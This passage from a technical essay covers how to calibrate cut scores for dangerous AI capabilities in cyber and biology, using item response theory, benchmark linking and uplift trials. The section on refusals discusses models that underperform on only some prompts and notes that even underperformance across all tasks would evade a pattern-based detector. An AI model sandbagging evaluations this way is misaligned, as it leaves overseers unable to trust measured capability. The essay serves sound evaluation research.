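Better reporting would show when a baseline is weak but wouldn't make it more precise. If experts' scores on the VCT have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the average of 19 experts has a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points. For an average near 22% and a slope of 0.1, this gives the cut score an error of 2 points on the ability scale. Halving that error would take 76 experts, and few fields of dangerous biology could spare that many for a day of testing. These estimates don't include the error in the slope.

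A usable baseline also needs to give people and models the same questions, scoring rule and number of attempts. Its designers should choose a group that matches the threshold's wording, such as first-year graduates or leading specialists, and recruit people who had no part in writing or checking the questions. They should set pay and time limits so that participants try as hard as someone would on the real task, and record whether any of them used AI.

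To place the group itself on a common scale, and not just convert one score, the same people would have to take other tests as well. Giving the same twenty virologists the VCT, a general science exam and a set of practical computer tasks would be more informative than testing three separate groups of twenty, because their results would connect the tests without an imposed ordering. Results for each person on each question would be even more useful, because evaluators could see how widely experts vary, choose a percentile openly, and recompute the cut score when they drop a faulty question.

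## What goes wrong when threshold tasks are not linked to general benchmarks

Twenty virologists who sat several tests would connect those tests to one another, and shared models do the same for threshold tasks and general benchmarks. If no model has taken both, evaluators can still fit a curve to the threshold tasks, but nothing fixes its position on the general scale. Take six invented models:

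| Model | General benchmark | Threshold tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A | not run | 20% |
| B | not run | 50% |
| C | not run | 80% |
| D | 27% | not run |
| E | 50% | not run |
| F | 73% | not run |

Suppose the general scale puts D at 140 and F at 160 by definition. The general benchmark then has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. For A, B and C, the scores show only that B's ability equals the difficulty of the threshold tasks and that A and C are equally far from it on either side. All of these versions predict the threshold scores perfectly:

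| Difficulty of the threshold tasks | Slope | Ability of A | Ability of B | Ability of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 0.20 | 123 | 130 | 137 |
| 150 | 0.10 | 136 | 150 | 164 |
| 170 | 0.05 | 142 | 170 | 198 |

If the required success rate is 80%, the cut score is C's ability, so it could be 137, 164 or 198. A model at 174, the ECI record, would be above the threshold in the first two versions and below it in the third. Running A, B and C on the threshold tasks a thousand more times wouldn't show which cut score is right, and neither would running D, E and F on additional general benchmarks.

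The two free quantities are a shift, which moves every threshold-task position by the same amount, and a stretch, which changes the size of the unit. Fixing the values of two models, as ECI does, determines both only if the scores form one connected table. The table above has two unconnected halves, so the second half needs its own shift and stretch, which can be determined only if the halves share models or tasks.

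Fitting software may still return a single answer if it assumes, as *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* does, that all abilities come from one bell curve. In the table above, this assumption would put the average ability of A, B and C close to that of D, E and F. If A, B and C were a developer's newest models and really 15 points more capable on average, the cut score would be about 15 points too low.

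### One shared model, then two

Suppose B also takes the general benchmark and scores 69%, which puts its ability at 158. Because B scored 50% on the threshold tasks, their difficulty is also 158. This fixes the shift between the two scales but not the stretch. The cut score for a 50% threshold is therefore 158, but the cut score for an 80% threshold still depends on the slope. It would be 165 with a slope of 0.20 and 186 with a slope of 0.05. If C had been the shared model, the 80% cut score would be definite and the 50% one would not. An evaluator who can test only one shared model should therefore pick one that scores close to the required success rate on the threshold tasks.

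Now suppose A takes the general benchmark too and scores 50%, which puts it at 150. Between A and B, the log-odds of the threshold scores rise by 1.386 over 8 points of ability. The slope is therefore 0.173 and the 80% cut score is 166. Small changes in the data move this result a long way:

| Change to the data | 80% cut score |
|---|---|
| None | 166 |
| A's ability is 148 instead of 150 | 168 |
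| B's ability is 160 instead of 158 | 170 |
| A passes one of ten threshold tasks instead of two | 163 |
| A passes three of ten threshold tasks instead of two | 171 |

If both abilities have a standard error of 2 points, the standard error is 4.5 points for the 80% cut score and 7.6 points for the 95% cut score, not counting noise in the threshold scores. These errors are larger because the cut scores lie outside the range of the two models' abilities, and the effect of any error in the slope of the line between the models grows with distance.

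Evaluators also can't detect a bad link from only two shared models, because a straight line always fits two points exactly. If A had run with weaker tools than B, the slope would be wrong but the fit would still look perfect. Evaluators need at least three shared models to have a chance of noticing the error.

### An audit of real links

Costa tested two links between benchmarks in an audit of the public record up to August 12, 2026. The first connects METR's old and new suites through seven shared models and has a stretch of 1.206 (interval 1.021 to 1.390). The second connects MMLU with MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with more answer options, through six shared models.

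Costa also calculated how large a stretch each link could detect. With seven models, the METR link has an 80% chance of detecting a stretch only if it is about 25% or more. The link between the two exams is about as insensitive. An 80% chance of detecting a 10% stretch would require about 31 shared models for METR's suites and 23 for the exams.

An error in the stretch moves a cut score in proportion to its distance from the centre of the shared models. If they centre on 145 and the cut score is 165, a 25% error moves it by 5 points and a 10% error moves it by 2. At the frontier's recent pace, 5 points is about four months of progress. Thresholds usually describe abilities that few models have reached, so their cut scores tend to be near or above the top of the shared models' range, where a stretch error causes a large shift.

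Suppose METR's old and new suites agree at one hour, and a policy has set a threshold of 40 hours on the old suite, which is 5.3 doublings above one hour. With a stretch of 1.206, the equivalent threshold on the new suite is about 86 hours, and the interval for the stretch gives a range of 43 to 169 hours. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, one doubling of the horizon corresponded to about 5 ECI points when the index launched, so this range is nearly 10 points wide. The true stretch could also be larger than 1.206, because Costa's regression treats the old horizons as exact, and error in them flattens the fitted line.

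In the exam link, the estimated stretch depends heavily on the choice of formula. It is 0.976 on the log-odds of the scores, which the logistic model uses, and this is close enough to 1 that the two exams seem to share a unit. On raw percentages it is 1.312, and on logarithms of the percentages it is 1.984. Even the 0.976 is weak evidence of a shared unit, since its interval runs from 0.793 to 1.159 and the link had only a 6% chance of detecting a departure from 1 that small, barely above the test's 5% false-alarm rate. Costa treats this link as a stress test because MMLU-Pro also changes the questions and the reasoning they require.

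The audit is one researcher's preprint and covers a selection of 62 models. Its figures of 23 and 31 models assume that future shared models would be as noisy and as closely bunched as the present ones. Bunching is easier to change than noise. By the usual formula for the error of a slope, doubling the spread of the shared models would cut the number needed for METR's suites from 31 to about ten.

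The audit also found that METR horizons are missing for all 35 of its open-weight models. The 26 models that have horizons are all closed, meaning their developers have not released the weights. Any link between METR's scale and a general one therefore rests on closed models, and nobody can tell from this record whether it also holds for open ones.

### Links that only look sound

Scores for the same model on the same benchmark may not link two scales if they were calculated differently. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* combines two public leaderboards that ran the same harmless MMLU questions and have 22 models in common. The first records the probability that a model assigns to the correct option, while the second records whether its answer was correct. A model that assigns 60% probability to the correct option on every question would score 60%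 on the first and 100% on the second. As a result, the 22 models tended to look more capable on the second leaderboard.

Converting the probabilities into right and wrong answers removed much of the average difference. The remaining difference varied between models and subjects, and sometimes changed direction. Subtracting an average offset would therefore leave errors for individual models, which is a serious problem when the link depends on two or three models.

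Published cyber results contain similar mismatches. Epoch AI lists many of them in the notes to its cyber scale.

OpenAI tests its models on 15 private simulated networks and publishes the results in its system cards. The models also take public benchmarks, which links the networks to general ability, but only through one company's models. Suppose that all of these models are 8 points better at network attacks than their general ability suggests. The calibration would then set the difficulty of the networks 8 points too low. The cut score would work for OpenAI's models but trigger too early for a competitor without that strength. Only results from other companies' models could expose the error. Reliance on internal tests also makes it hard for outsiders to check whether a model has crossed a threshold, as Anterola and colleagues point out.

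A test that an outside firm owns avoids part of this problem. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have reported results on CyScenarioBench, which was built by the security company Irregular. Irregular confirmed to Epoch AI that the results are comparable between companies. Claude Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of the runs and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 16.6%. Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark both scored 0%, which gives only a lower bound on the test's difficulty, so the results that are useful for linking it to general benchmarks still come from few developers.

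**Different numbers of attempts.** OpenAI gives its models 12 or 16 attempts at its own cyber tests, while most other cyber benchmarks allow one. A model with a 10% chance of solving a puzzle on each attempt would solve 72% of puzzles within 12 independent attempts. Treating that 72% as a single-attempt score would overstate the model's ability by 21 points, at a slope of 0.15.

Subtracting a fixed number of points can't correct this, because the gap between the single-attempt and best-of-12 cut scores grows with the required success rate. If attempts are independent, the best-of-12 cut score is 19 points lower at a required rate of 50%, 22 points lower at 80% and 28 points lower at 95%. Real attempts are not independent, so the true gaps are smaller, and evaluators would have to measure by how much.

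In published cyber results, "Claude Mythos Preview" refers to two models: an early internal checkpoint, which was close to GPT-5.5, and the stronger version that partners received in April 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the April version was about 7 months ahead of the trend in cyber ability and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead. If cyber ability rises by 14 points a year, the two versions are about 5 points apart. An evaluator who paired the early version's cyber scores with the April version's general scores would overestimate the difficulty of the cyber tasks by about 5 points.

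Biology results have the same problem when a developer tests several versions of a model, some without safeguards, and reports the highest score. The general benchmark scores usually come from the released version, so the link matches one version's biology skill to another version's general ability.

OpenAI ran its capture-the-flag puzzles in one setup for models up to o3 and in a rebuilt one from GPT-5 onwards, and no model in the published results took both. The jump in scores between o3 and GPT-5 could come from better models, an easier setup or both, and the puzzle scores alone can't separate these. Epoch AI keeps the two sets of results separate and links the models through other benchmarks. OpenAI also runs only 34 of the 40 environments in CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on web applications, and withholds the vulnerability description and source code, so its scores are not comparable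 with those of a model that received the description.

In biology, GPT-5.5 and Beam both scored about 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test, but on different versions. Testing one model on both versions could show how much they differ in difficulty.

### Refusals that count as failures

Models often refuse requests that look dangerous, and a grader that records only success or failure counts a refusal as a failure. General benchmarks rarely provoke refusals, so refusals lower a model's score on threshold tasks but barely affect its measured general ability.

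Suppose the threshold tasks have a difficulty of 147.3 and a slope of 0.15, which puts the true 80% cut score at 156.5. Two shared models, at 150 and 162, could solve 60% and 90% of the tasks, but both refuse 30% of them at random:

| Model's ability | Tasks it could solve | Recorded score |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 60% | 42% |
| 162 | 90% | 63% |

The recorded scores give a difficulty of 154.5 and a slope of 0.071, which put the 80% cut score at 174. That is more than 17 points too high, or over a year of progress at the frontier. Refusals lower the stronger model's score more, which flattens the curve and raises the cut score for any high success rate. A model that refuses 30% of the tasks could never score 80%, however capable it became.

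This error is dangerous because it delays safeguards, and attackers may later find a way around the refusals. It also varies between developers. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* found that refusal strictness is a separate dimension among 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and has almost no correlation with truthfulness. Models of equal ability can therefore refuse at very different rates, and evaluators can't predict these differences from a general benchmark score. CAISI avoided part of the problem by switching off system-level safeguards. Evaluators who can't do this should at least record refusals as a separate outcome. Dropping refused tasks from the score works in the example because the refusals are random, but real models are more likely to refuse the tasks that look most dangerous, which may also be the hardest.

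Some refusals are harder to spot because the model gives a poor answer instead of declining. The same paper tested a statistic that flags improbable patterns, such as passing hard tasks while failing easy ones. The statistic flagged at least 80% of the runs in which instructions made a model overcautious on only some prompts, with false alarms on 10% of ordinary models. But these were safety prompts, and the models were following instructions. A model that underperformed evenly across all tasks would produce a normal-looking pattern, so evaluators could notice the drop only by comparing the result with an earlier estimate of the model's ability.

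### When the fit can be trusted

Even with clean protocols and several shared models, the fitting method can fail. The faster fitting methods that Jiang and colleagues tested became unreliable when there were few models or when abilities were not normally distributed. A group of shared models will usually be small, and its abilities will cluster around the few generations that developers still offer.

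Evaluators can check slope estimates by splitting the models into two halves, calibrating the tasks on each half separately and comparing the results. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* did this with the 25 prompts that had the steepest slopes in the first half. Without prior assumptions, those prompts kept on average only 28% of their slope in the second half on one benchmark and 38% on another. With prior assumptions, they kept 68% and 76%. Some slopes are overestimated by chance, and picking the steepest tasks favors those. If a task's true slope is 28% of its estimate, its 80% cut score is about three and a half times as far from its difficulty as evaluators think.

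Educational testers usually link tests through shared questions, called anchors, instead of shared test-takers. Suppose three public tasks used as anchors have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 on the threshold tasks' own scale and 145, 155 and 165 on the general scale. One unit on the threshold scale then equals 10 general points, and its zero is at 155, so a threshold task at 0.8 has a general difficulty of 163. *The stability of IRT parameters under several test equating conditions* (Weber, Becker and colleagues, 2026) simulated such links with different numbers of test-takers, anchors and questions. Fewer than 100 test-takers gave inadequate results, and 100 or 500 were acceptable only under some conditions. Anchors that sharply separated stronger from weaker test-takers and low chances of guessing correctly helped a lot, while the choice among five linking formulas made little difference.

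No threshold test will have 100 models that are really different. But Weber and colleagues estimated parameters for every question from single answers. Evaluators who link whole sets of tasks need to estimate only a shift and a stretch, and they can run each model many times to reduce the noise in its score. Costa's 23 to 31 models are therefore a better guide for them. With so few models, they should be cautious about linking single tasks, especially those that only one or two models have solved.

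### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is for every developer to run its threshold tasks on a shared panel of models. The panel should range from models that fail nearly all of the tasks to models that pass most of them, and it should include several model families so that one company's strengths don't distort the difficulty estimates. Open-weight models suit this role because anyone can keep a copy, and no provider can replace it with another model under the same name. Their main drawback is that the strongest models are mostly closed, so developers would also have to give each other, or a government institute, access to some of those.

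A developer can run a panel of models on its private tasks in-house and publish the scores, which lets outsiders place the tasks on a general scale without seeing them. The main drawback is the compute this takes. UK AISI allows 100 million tokens per attempt on its simulated network, so ten attempts by each of ten models could use up to 10 billion tokens. Using 31 models would raise that to 31 billion, which is a strong reason to choose a small panel of models that are far apart in ability.

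More data can also make a calibration worse. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* simulated adding models with noisy pass/fail answers to a group with precise probabilities. The error in the task parameters increased at first, because the fit gave every observation the same weight. A panel with ten attempts from some models and one from others should give the single attempts less weight.

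Public anchor tasks take less work, because developers would add them to tests they already run. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) describes a way to choose them by keeping only tasks that at least one model in a reference panel solves between 20% and 80% of the time. The paper also acknowledges that such a set places a new model poorly if its ability is outside the panel's range, and it extends the scale by generating new tasks near the model's level. For dangerous capabilities, somebody would have to write those harder tasks and check that they are safe to share.

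Another obstacle is having too few anchors. Weber and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that tests should share at least 20 questions, or 20% of the test if that is more. OpenAI's set of simulated networks has only 15 tasks in total. Public anchors can also leak into training data. New models would then do better on the anchors than on other tasks of the same difficulty, so evaluators would overestimate their ability. The threshold tasks would look harder than they are, and the cut score would be too high.

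Testers limit leaks by replacing some anchors in each new edition, so a chain of partial overlaps connects the first edition to the last. Stretch errors compound along this chain. If each link has an independent error of 10%, the total error is about 14% after two links and 20% after four. After four links, a cut score 20 points above the centre of the scale would be uncertain by 4 points from this source alone.

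A fixed elicitation protocol would remove the mismatches in attempts, tools and token budgets. But a fixed budget can understate the strongest models, or even change their order, as Costa notes. Evaluators can keep the fixed protocol for the link and measure the gain from better elicitation separately. If better tools raise a few panel models from 50% to 65% on the threshold tasks, the gain equals about 4 points at a slope of 0.15. The cut score for models under the fixed protocol should then be 4 points lower. This correction could become too small as models get better at using tools, so evaluators would have to repeat the measurement for each generation.

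Publishing results for each task would let outsiders repair many links themselves. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for this in general, because such data show whether single questions work as intended and whether a benchmark measures one ability or a mixture. ExploitBench, a test of attacks on a browser component, publishes full runs for most models, so Epoch AI could apply its own scoring rule, which takes the better result for each vulnerability from runs with and without extra prompting. The runs of the April version of Claude Mythos Preview were not public, so Epoch AI had to use the averages on the benchmark's website. As a result, this model, the strongest in the comparison, is scored by a slightly different rule from the others.

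Developers have a good reason not to publish dangerous tasks, and a list of which ones a model can do might help an attacker choose a model. They could instead publish a table that gives each task a code number and records whether each attempt was a success, a failure or a refusal, along with the model version and token budget. Outsiders could use it to refit the curve, leave out tasks that later turn out to be broken, and check whether certain tasks are unusually easy for one developer's models.

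## Whether general ability predicts dangerous ability

A useful cut score requires sound links between threshold tasks and general benchmarks, and models of equal general ability must also have about the same chance of passing the threshold tasks. If two models score 160 on the general scale but one passes 80% of the threshold tasks and the other passes 40%, no point on that scale separates the dangerous models from the rest.

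### How much one ability explains

Ho and colleagues fitted a single ability value per model to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit explained 71% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. If scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points across models, the typical error is about 13 points for the first group and 11 for the second. Ho and colleagues used these same scores to estimate the fit's roughly 250 parameters, so errors on new scores would probably be larger.

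Other data support this. Krumdick and colleagues found that one dimension explains almost 70% of the variance in their models' answers, and that at most three dimensions are distinguishable from random noise. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, so a benchmark's ranking of models predicts rankings in other categories almost as well as in its own.

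These figures overstate how well general ability separates models released at about the same time. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. Suppose each model's ability on two benchmarks deviates independently from its general ability, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If general ability has a standard deviation of 15 points across several years of models, the two benchmarks' ability estimates have a correlation of 0.90. Among current frontier models, where that standard deviation might be only 4 points, the correlation falls to 0.39. A developer with a new model needs to know how it compares with the latest models, for which general ability is least informative.

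Krumdick and colleagues also tested mostly short tasks with clear correct answers. They warn that long tasks with planning and heavy tool use may require abilities that their questions hardly cover. Most cyber and autonomy thresholds concern tasks of this kind.

### Company profiles and specialised models

Some of the variation in benchmark scores that general ability doesn't explain is systematic. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* named the second dimension after Anthropic's models. Ho and colleagues describe it as strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics, a common profile among Claude models. Their own fit shows similar deviations. On SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than its general ability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, a location-guessing test, Gemini models did better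 than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

They call this weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things. If it holds, a cut score on general ability for a coding-heavy cyber threshold would tend to trigger too late for Claude models and too early for Gemini models.

Dangerous ability is harder to predict from general ability in specialised models. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI value even if it is very capable in its domain. A small model trained mostly on exploit code could pass a cyber threshold while scoring far below the cut score on the general scale, and a developer who ran only general benchmarks would miss this.

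### Mythos Preview's lead in cyber operations

Claude Mythos Preview looks like a clear case of dangerous ability being ahead of general ability. Epoch AI estimates that it is 7 months ahead of the Cyber-ECI trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and that GPT-5.5 is 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). At 14 points a year, Mythos Preview's lead is about 8 points, with an interval of 3.5 to 15. If its general ability had been exactly on trend, a general cut score would have underestimated its cyber ability by about 8 points.

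However, Mythos Preview's general ability was probably ahead of trend too. Measured from Claude Opus 4.5, its score of 161 on Anthropic's version of the index was about 10 points above the earlier trend, or 7 to 8 months ahead. Measured from Opus 4.6, it was about 5 months ahead. The comparison is rough because the two indices use different data and trend lines, and Mythos Preview's general score has a large error bar. But it gives no reason to think the cyber lead was much larger than the general one, and a single ability may be enough to explain both leads.

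The more convincing evidence for several abilities is within cyber operations. An attacker has to find a weakness and then build an exploit for it. Epoch AI found a clear jump in exploit development, mostly from four sets of tests: ExploitGym, ExploitBench, SCONE-Bench and UK AISI's simulated networks. For finding weaknesses in source code, it found no unsaturated benchmark and had to rely on other evidence:

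- At 21 organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, after Mythos Preview's release. Anthropic had also offered its partners up to $100 million in credits, so the increase could reflect more searching instead of a better searcher.
- The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, got one low-severity vulnerability and four false positives from the model. Earlier AI scanners had already searched the code.
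- The startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had showcased.

Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding weaknesses, and that Mythos Preview was better at this mainly because it reported fewer false positives and judged severity more accurately. Cyber-ECI consists mostly of exploit benchmarks, so it measures the ability to exploit weaknesses much better than the ability to find them.

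### A threshold over two abilities

With two abilities, the chance of success on a task depends on a weighted sum:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (w₁ × ability₁ + w₂ × ability₂ − difficulty)))

Setting P to the required success rate *p* and solving gives

w₁ × ability₁ + w₂ × ability₂ = difficulty + ln(p / (1 − p)) / a

This is the equation of a straight line. Every model on the line has exactly the required success rate, and every model above it has a higher one. With three abilities the line becomes a plane.

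As an invented example, take a cyber task with a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.15, a weight of 0.6 on general ability and a weight of 0.4 on exploit-writing ability. For a required success rate of 80%, the weighted sum must reach 160 + 1.386/0.15 = 169.2. Many combinations do this:

| General ability | Exploit-writing ability needed |
|---|---|
| 160 | 183.1 |
| 165 | 175.6 |
| 170 | 168.1 |
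| 175 | 160.6 |
| 180 | 153.1 |

A model that is one point weaker in general ability needs 1.5 more points of exploit-writing ability to have the same success rate. Two models with a general ability of 165 can be on opposite sides of the threshold. One with an exploit-writing ability of 160 succeeds 61% of the time, and one with 180 succeeds 84% of the time.

The weighted sum is a single number, so the threshold is again a single cut score, 169.2, on a scale made for this task. The standard error is also easy to calculate. If a model's general ability is 165 ± 2 and its exploit-writing ability is 172 ± 5, its weighted sum is 167.8 with a standard error of 2.3, assuming the two errors are independent. The model then has about a 27% chance of being past the threshold. But a biology task would have different weights, so each threshold needs its own composite scale, and evaluators have to estimate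 the weights as well as the difficulty.

The straight line also assumes that a strength can always make up for a weakness. This is wrong for an attack with two separate stages, where the chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Let finding a weakness have a difficulty of 150 and exploiting it a difficulty of 160, both with a slope of 0.15, and let the required success rate for the whole attack be 50%:

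| Ability to find weaknesses | Chance of finding one | Exploit-writing ability needed |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 50% | None is enough |
| 155 | 68% | 166.8 |
| 160 | 82% | 163.0 |
| 170 | 95% | 160.7 |

The threshold is now a curve with a corner. No amount of exploit-writing skill makes up for an ability of 150 or less at finding weaknesses, and beyond 170, extra skill at finding them hardly matters. A straight line fitted to models near the corner would misplace specialist models, which are very strong at one stage and weak at the other.

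### What each kind of scale costs in data

Evaluators can place a threshold on one general scale, on a separate scale for each domain, or on a general scale corrected for the domain.

| | Needed for calibration | Needed for each new model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| General scale | A panel of models that took both the threshold tasks and general benchmarks | General benchmarks | Misses models that are unusually strong in the domain |
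| Scale for each domain | Many models on many benchmarks in every domain | A full set of domain tests | Wide error intervals |
| General scale with a correction | Models from several companies, tested on both | General benchmarks and a few domain tests | Evaluators must know how far models usually deviate |

The general scale takes by far the least compute, since most of the scores already exist. Separate domain scales take a lot of compute because their tests do. Krumdick and colleagues needed 7.1 million answers for their calibration, but they could then place a new model with only 22,000 tokens by picking informative questions that took few tokens to answer. A single attempt at UK AISI's simulated network can use 100 million tokens, enough to place about 4,500 models this way.

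The correction takes a model's general ability as a first guess and moves it towards the domain result. The weight on the domain result is d²/(d² + e²), where d is the usual deviation of models from their general ability and e is the error of the domain test. If models usually deviate by 4 points and the cyber tests have an error of 5, the weight is 16/41. A model with a general ability of 160 whose cyber tests alone give 168 then has a corrected estimate of 163.1. If further cyber tests reduce the error to 2 points and still give 168, the weight rises to 16/20 and the estimate to 166.4.

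Evaluators can estimate the usual deviation only from models that have taken tests of both general and dangerous ability. The estimate has an error of about 16% with 20 such models and about 32% with six.

Krumdick and colleagues offer some evidence for this compromise. When they had few tasks and questions, a statistical model with one ability often predicted better than a plain model with several. A nested version, in which every question depends on general ability and the fit discourages departures from it, matched the one-ability model and still predicted well as data grew. Data on dangerous capabilities are scarce, so a general scale with a correction looks like the best choice for them, provided that every new AI model takes at least a few domain tests. Fitting several free abilities to sparse scores risks the problem the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab had, when its runs disagreed about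 where to place people.

### Whether passing the tasks means danger

A model can pass threshold tasks and still add little to what a would-be attacker can do. Evaluators can test this directly by giving people the model and measuring what they achieve.

One randomized trial tested whether access to language models from mid-2025 helped 153 novices in a wet lab, where people handle real biological materials. On the main outcome, 5.2% of those with access succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without. By then, models had already outscored the average expert on the Virology Capabilities Test, so models that gave these novices no measurable advantage would have passed a cut score set at expert level on that test.

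The trial doesn't show that the models were harmless, though. The percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, the data are compatible with the models cutting the success rate to about a fifth, almost tripling it, or anything in between. The trial can't rule out the doubling that Anthropic once used as a criterion. A trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. Later models may also help more.

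Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that studies like this should be routine and should err towards detecting danger. They recommend at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter, and give a fivefold increase as an example. The trial was large enough by that standard, since detecting a fivefold increase from 6.6% would take only about 53 people per group. Whether the null result is reassuring depends on whether a twofold increase is already dangerous.

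They also want every study to test people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. A cut score describes only how the model does alone. If the model does well alone but people do no better with it than without it, the obstacle is probably the hands-on work or how people use the model's advice, and a higher score on written tasks won't remove it.

Earlier uplift studies are few and inconsistent. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public ones, only one of which released its data. Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported an uplift ratio of 2.1 on planning how to acquire a biological weapon, but Anthropic's next system card reported 1.5 for the same model on that kind of task. An OpenAI study with 100 participants found a ratio of 1.15, which was not statistically significant.

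Such studies take months, so Vaccaro and colleagues propose to predict uplift from benchmark scores:

uplift = β₁ × score on benchmark 1 + β₂ × score on benchmark 2 + …

The coefficients for predicting uplift would come from past studies, and each domain would have its own benchmarks. Biology might use graduate-level exams and a test of how reliably the model follows instructions, while cyber operations might use general coding and exploit writing. Developers would run a new human study only as a spot check or when the predicted uplift passed a set value. This would connect the ability scale to uplift, which is what the lower biology thresholds describe.

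No paper has fitted such a formula to data on dangerous tasks, and the existing studies hardly have enough data to support one. The largest set of ratios for one task covers three Claude models (1.32, 1.82 and 1.97). A formula with two benchmarks and a constant would fit those three numbers perfectly, whatever the benchmarks were. The ratio is also unreliable when few people succeed unaided. If one of 20 people succeeds with a model and none of 20 succeeds without one, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues would treat that as a sign of a new capability, although the true unaided success rate could be as high as 14%.

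Researchers can't ethically test the real dangerous task, so they use a safe substitute. The paper suggests accepting a substitute if it explains more than 25% of the variation in outcomes on similar tasks. That is a low bar, because a substitute that just meets it reduces the typical prediction error by only 13%. An appendix uses an even lower one, a correlation of 0.25, or about 6% of the variation.

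### Whether equal steps mean equal gains

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that an ability scale reliably shows which of two models is better, but not by how much. This objection would apply even if one ability explained every score. A higher score on a maths test is evidence of being better at maths, but scoring six marks rather than four doesn't mean being 50% better.

The size of each step on the scale comes from the logistic curve, which the people fitting the data chose in advance. Lewis points out that in Epoch AI's own comparison, a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fit benchmark scores about equally well, explaining 86.8% of the variation against 86.4% for the logistic curve. But the two curves imply very different step sizes. If going from 50% to 80% on a benchmark is worth 10 points of ability, then going from 80% to 98% is worth another 18 points on the logistic curve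 but only 6 on the straight line.

Time horizons have the same problem. Early in 2026, the frontier had a horizon of about 12 hours, which was 30% of the way to a 40-hour threshold if progress is counted in hours, or 85% if it is counted in doublings from one minute. Lewis notes that if hours were a true measure of capability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) to Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) would be larger than all progress before Opus 4.5.

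This matters most for thresholds on the speed of progress, which compare distances on the scale at different dates. Ho and colleagues found that frontier ability grew 1.95 times as fast after April 2024 as before. Lewis suggests that the tests could account for part of this increase. Many benchmarks introduced since 2024 test the kind of multi-step reasoning that newer models are trained for, and their slopes are about 1.5 times as steep as those of older benchmarks. He concedes that a real acceleration, correctly measured, would fit the data equally well. Even without this difference in slopes, Ho and colleagues' detector found an acceleration 38% of the time on average in simulations that had none.

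One reply is that the choice of curve changes less than the objection implies. Lewis calls it a relatively minor issue for the overall picture, because simple ranks have a correlation of about 0.97 with the original ECI values. He considers the assumption that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape a more serious weakness, since without it the scale gives only the order. In a discussion of *General capability*, he also accepts that the tendency of models to improve across many tests at once partly validates the idea of a more capable model.

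A second reply is that distance on the scale is meaningful because it predicts success rates. If a cut score of 160 corresponds to 80% success on a task with a slope of 0.15, a model at 153 should succeed about 58% of the time. Evaluators can check that prediction without deciding whether seven points is a large or small gain in capability. This seems right, but only for the tasks used to make the prediction.

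The reply for forecasts is similar. Suppose horizons were 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours at intervals of four months. If the doublings continue, the horizon reaches 40 hours in about 9 months. If it instead keeps growing by the latest gain of 4 hours per interval, it takes 32 months. The past data fit the doublings better, so a scale on which the past trend is a straight line is a reasonable choice for a short forecast. Using that scale still assumes that the trend will continue, and the forecast depends more on this assumption the further away the cut score is.

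The objection doesn't affect the order of models. Stretching or squeezing the scale moves the model and the cut score together, so a model past the threshold stays past it, and the estimated probability that it is past doesn't change. Cut scores at a required success rate of 50% are the safest, because the logistic curve and the straight line put 50% at the same point and differ more as the rate approaches 100%. Models also have to be ordered by the right ability, since one model can be ahead of another in general ability and behind it in exploit writing.

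Reading distance as nearness to danger doesn't survive. Danger can rise suddenly over a short stretch of the scale, as in an attack of ten equally hard steps in which a single failure ends the attempt. With a slope of 0.15 and independent steps, the chance of completing it changes like this:

| Ability relative to the difficulty of a step | Chance on one step | Chance of completing the attack |
|---|---|---|
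| 0 | 50% | 0.1% |
| +5 | 68% | 2% |
| +10 | 82% | 13% |
| +15 | 90% | 37% |
| +20 | 95% | 62% |

The first five points add 2 percentage points to the chance of a complete attack, and the third five points add 23. A model "ten points short" of a cut score could be almost harmless or already a serious risk, depending on the task. *AI benchmarking has a y-axis problem* recommends tracking milestones or zones of capability instead of collapsing them into one number. A developer could report the model's expected success on the complete threshold task and on each of its stages, along with the model's distance from the cut score.
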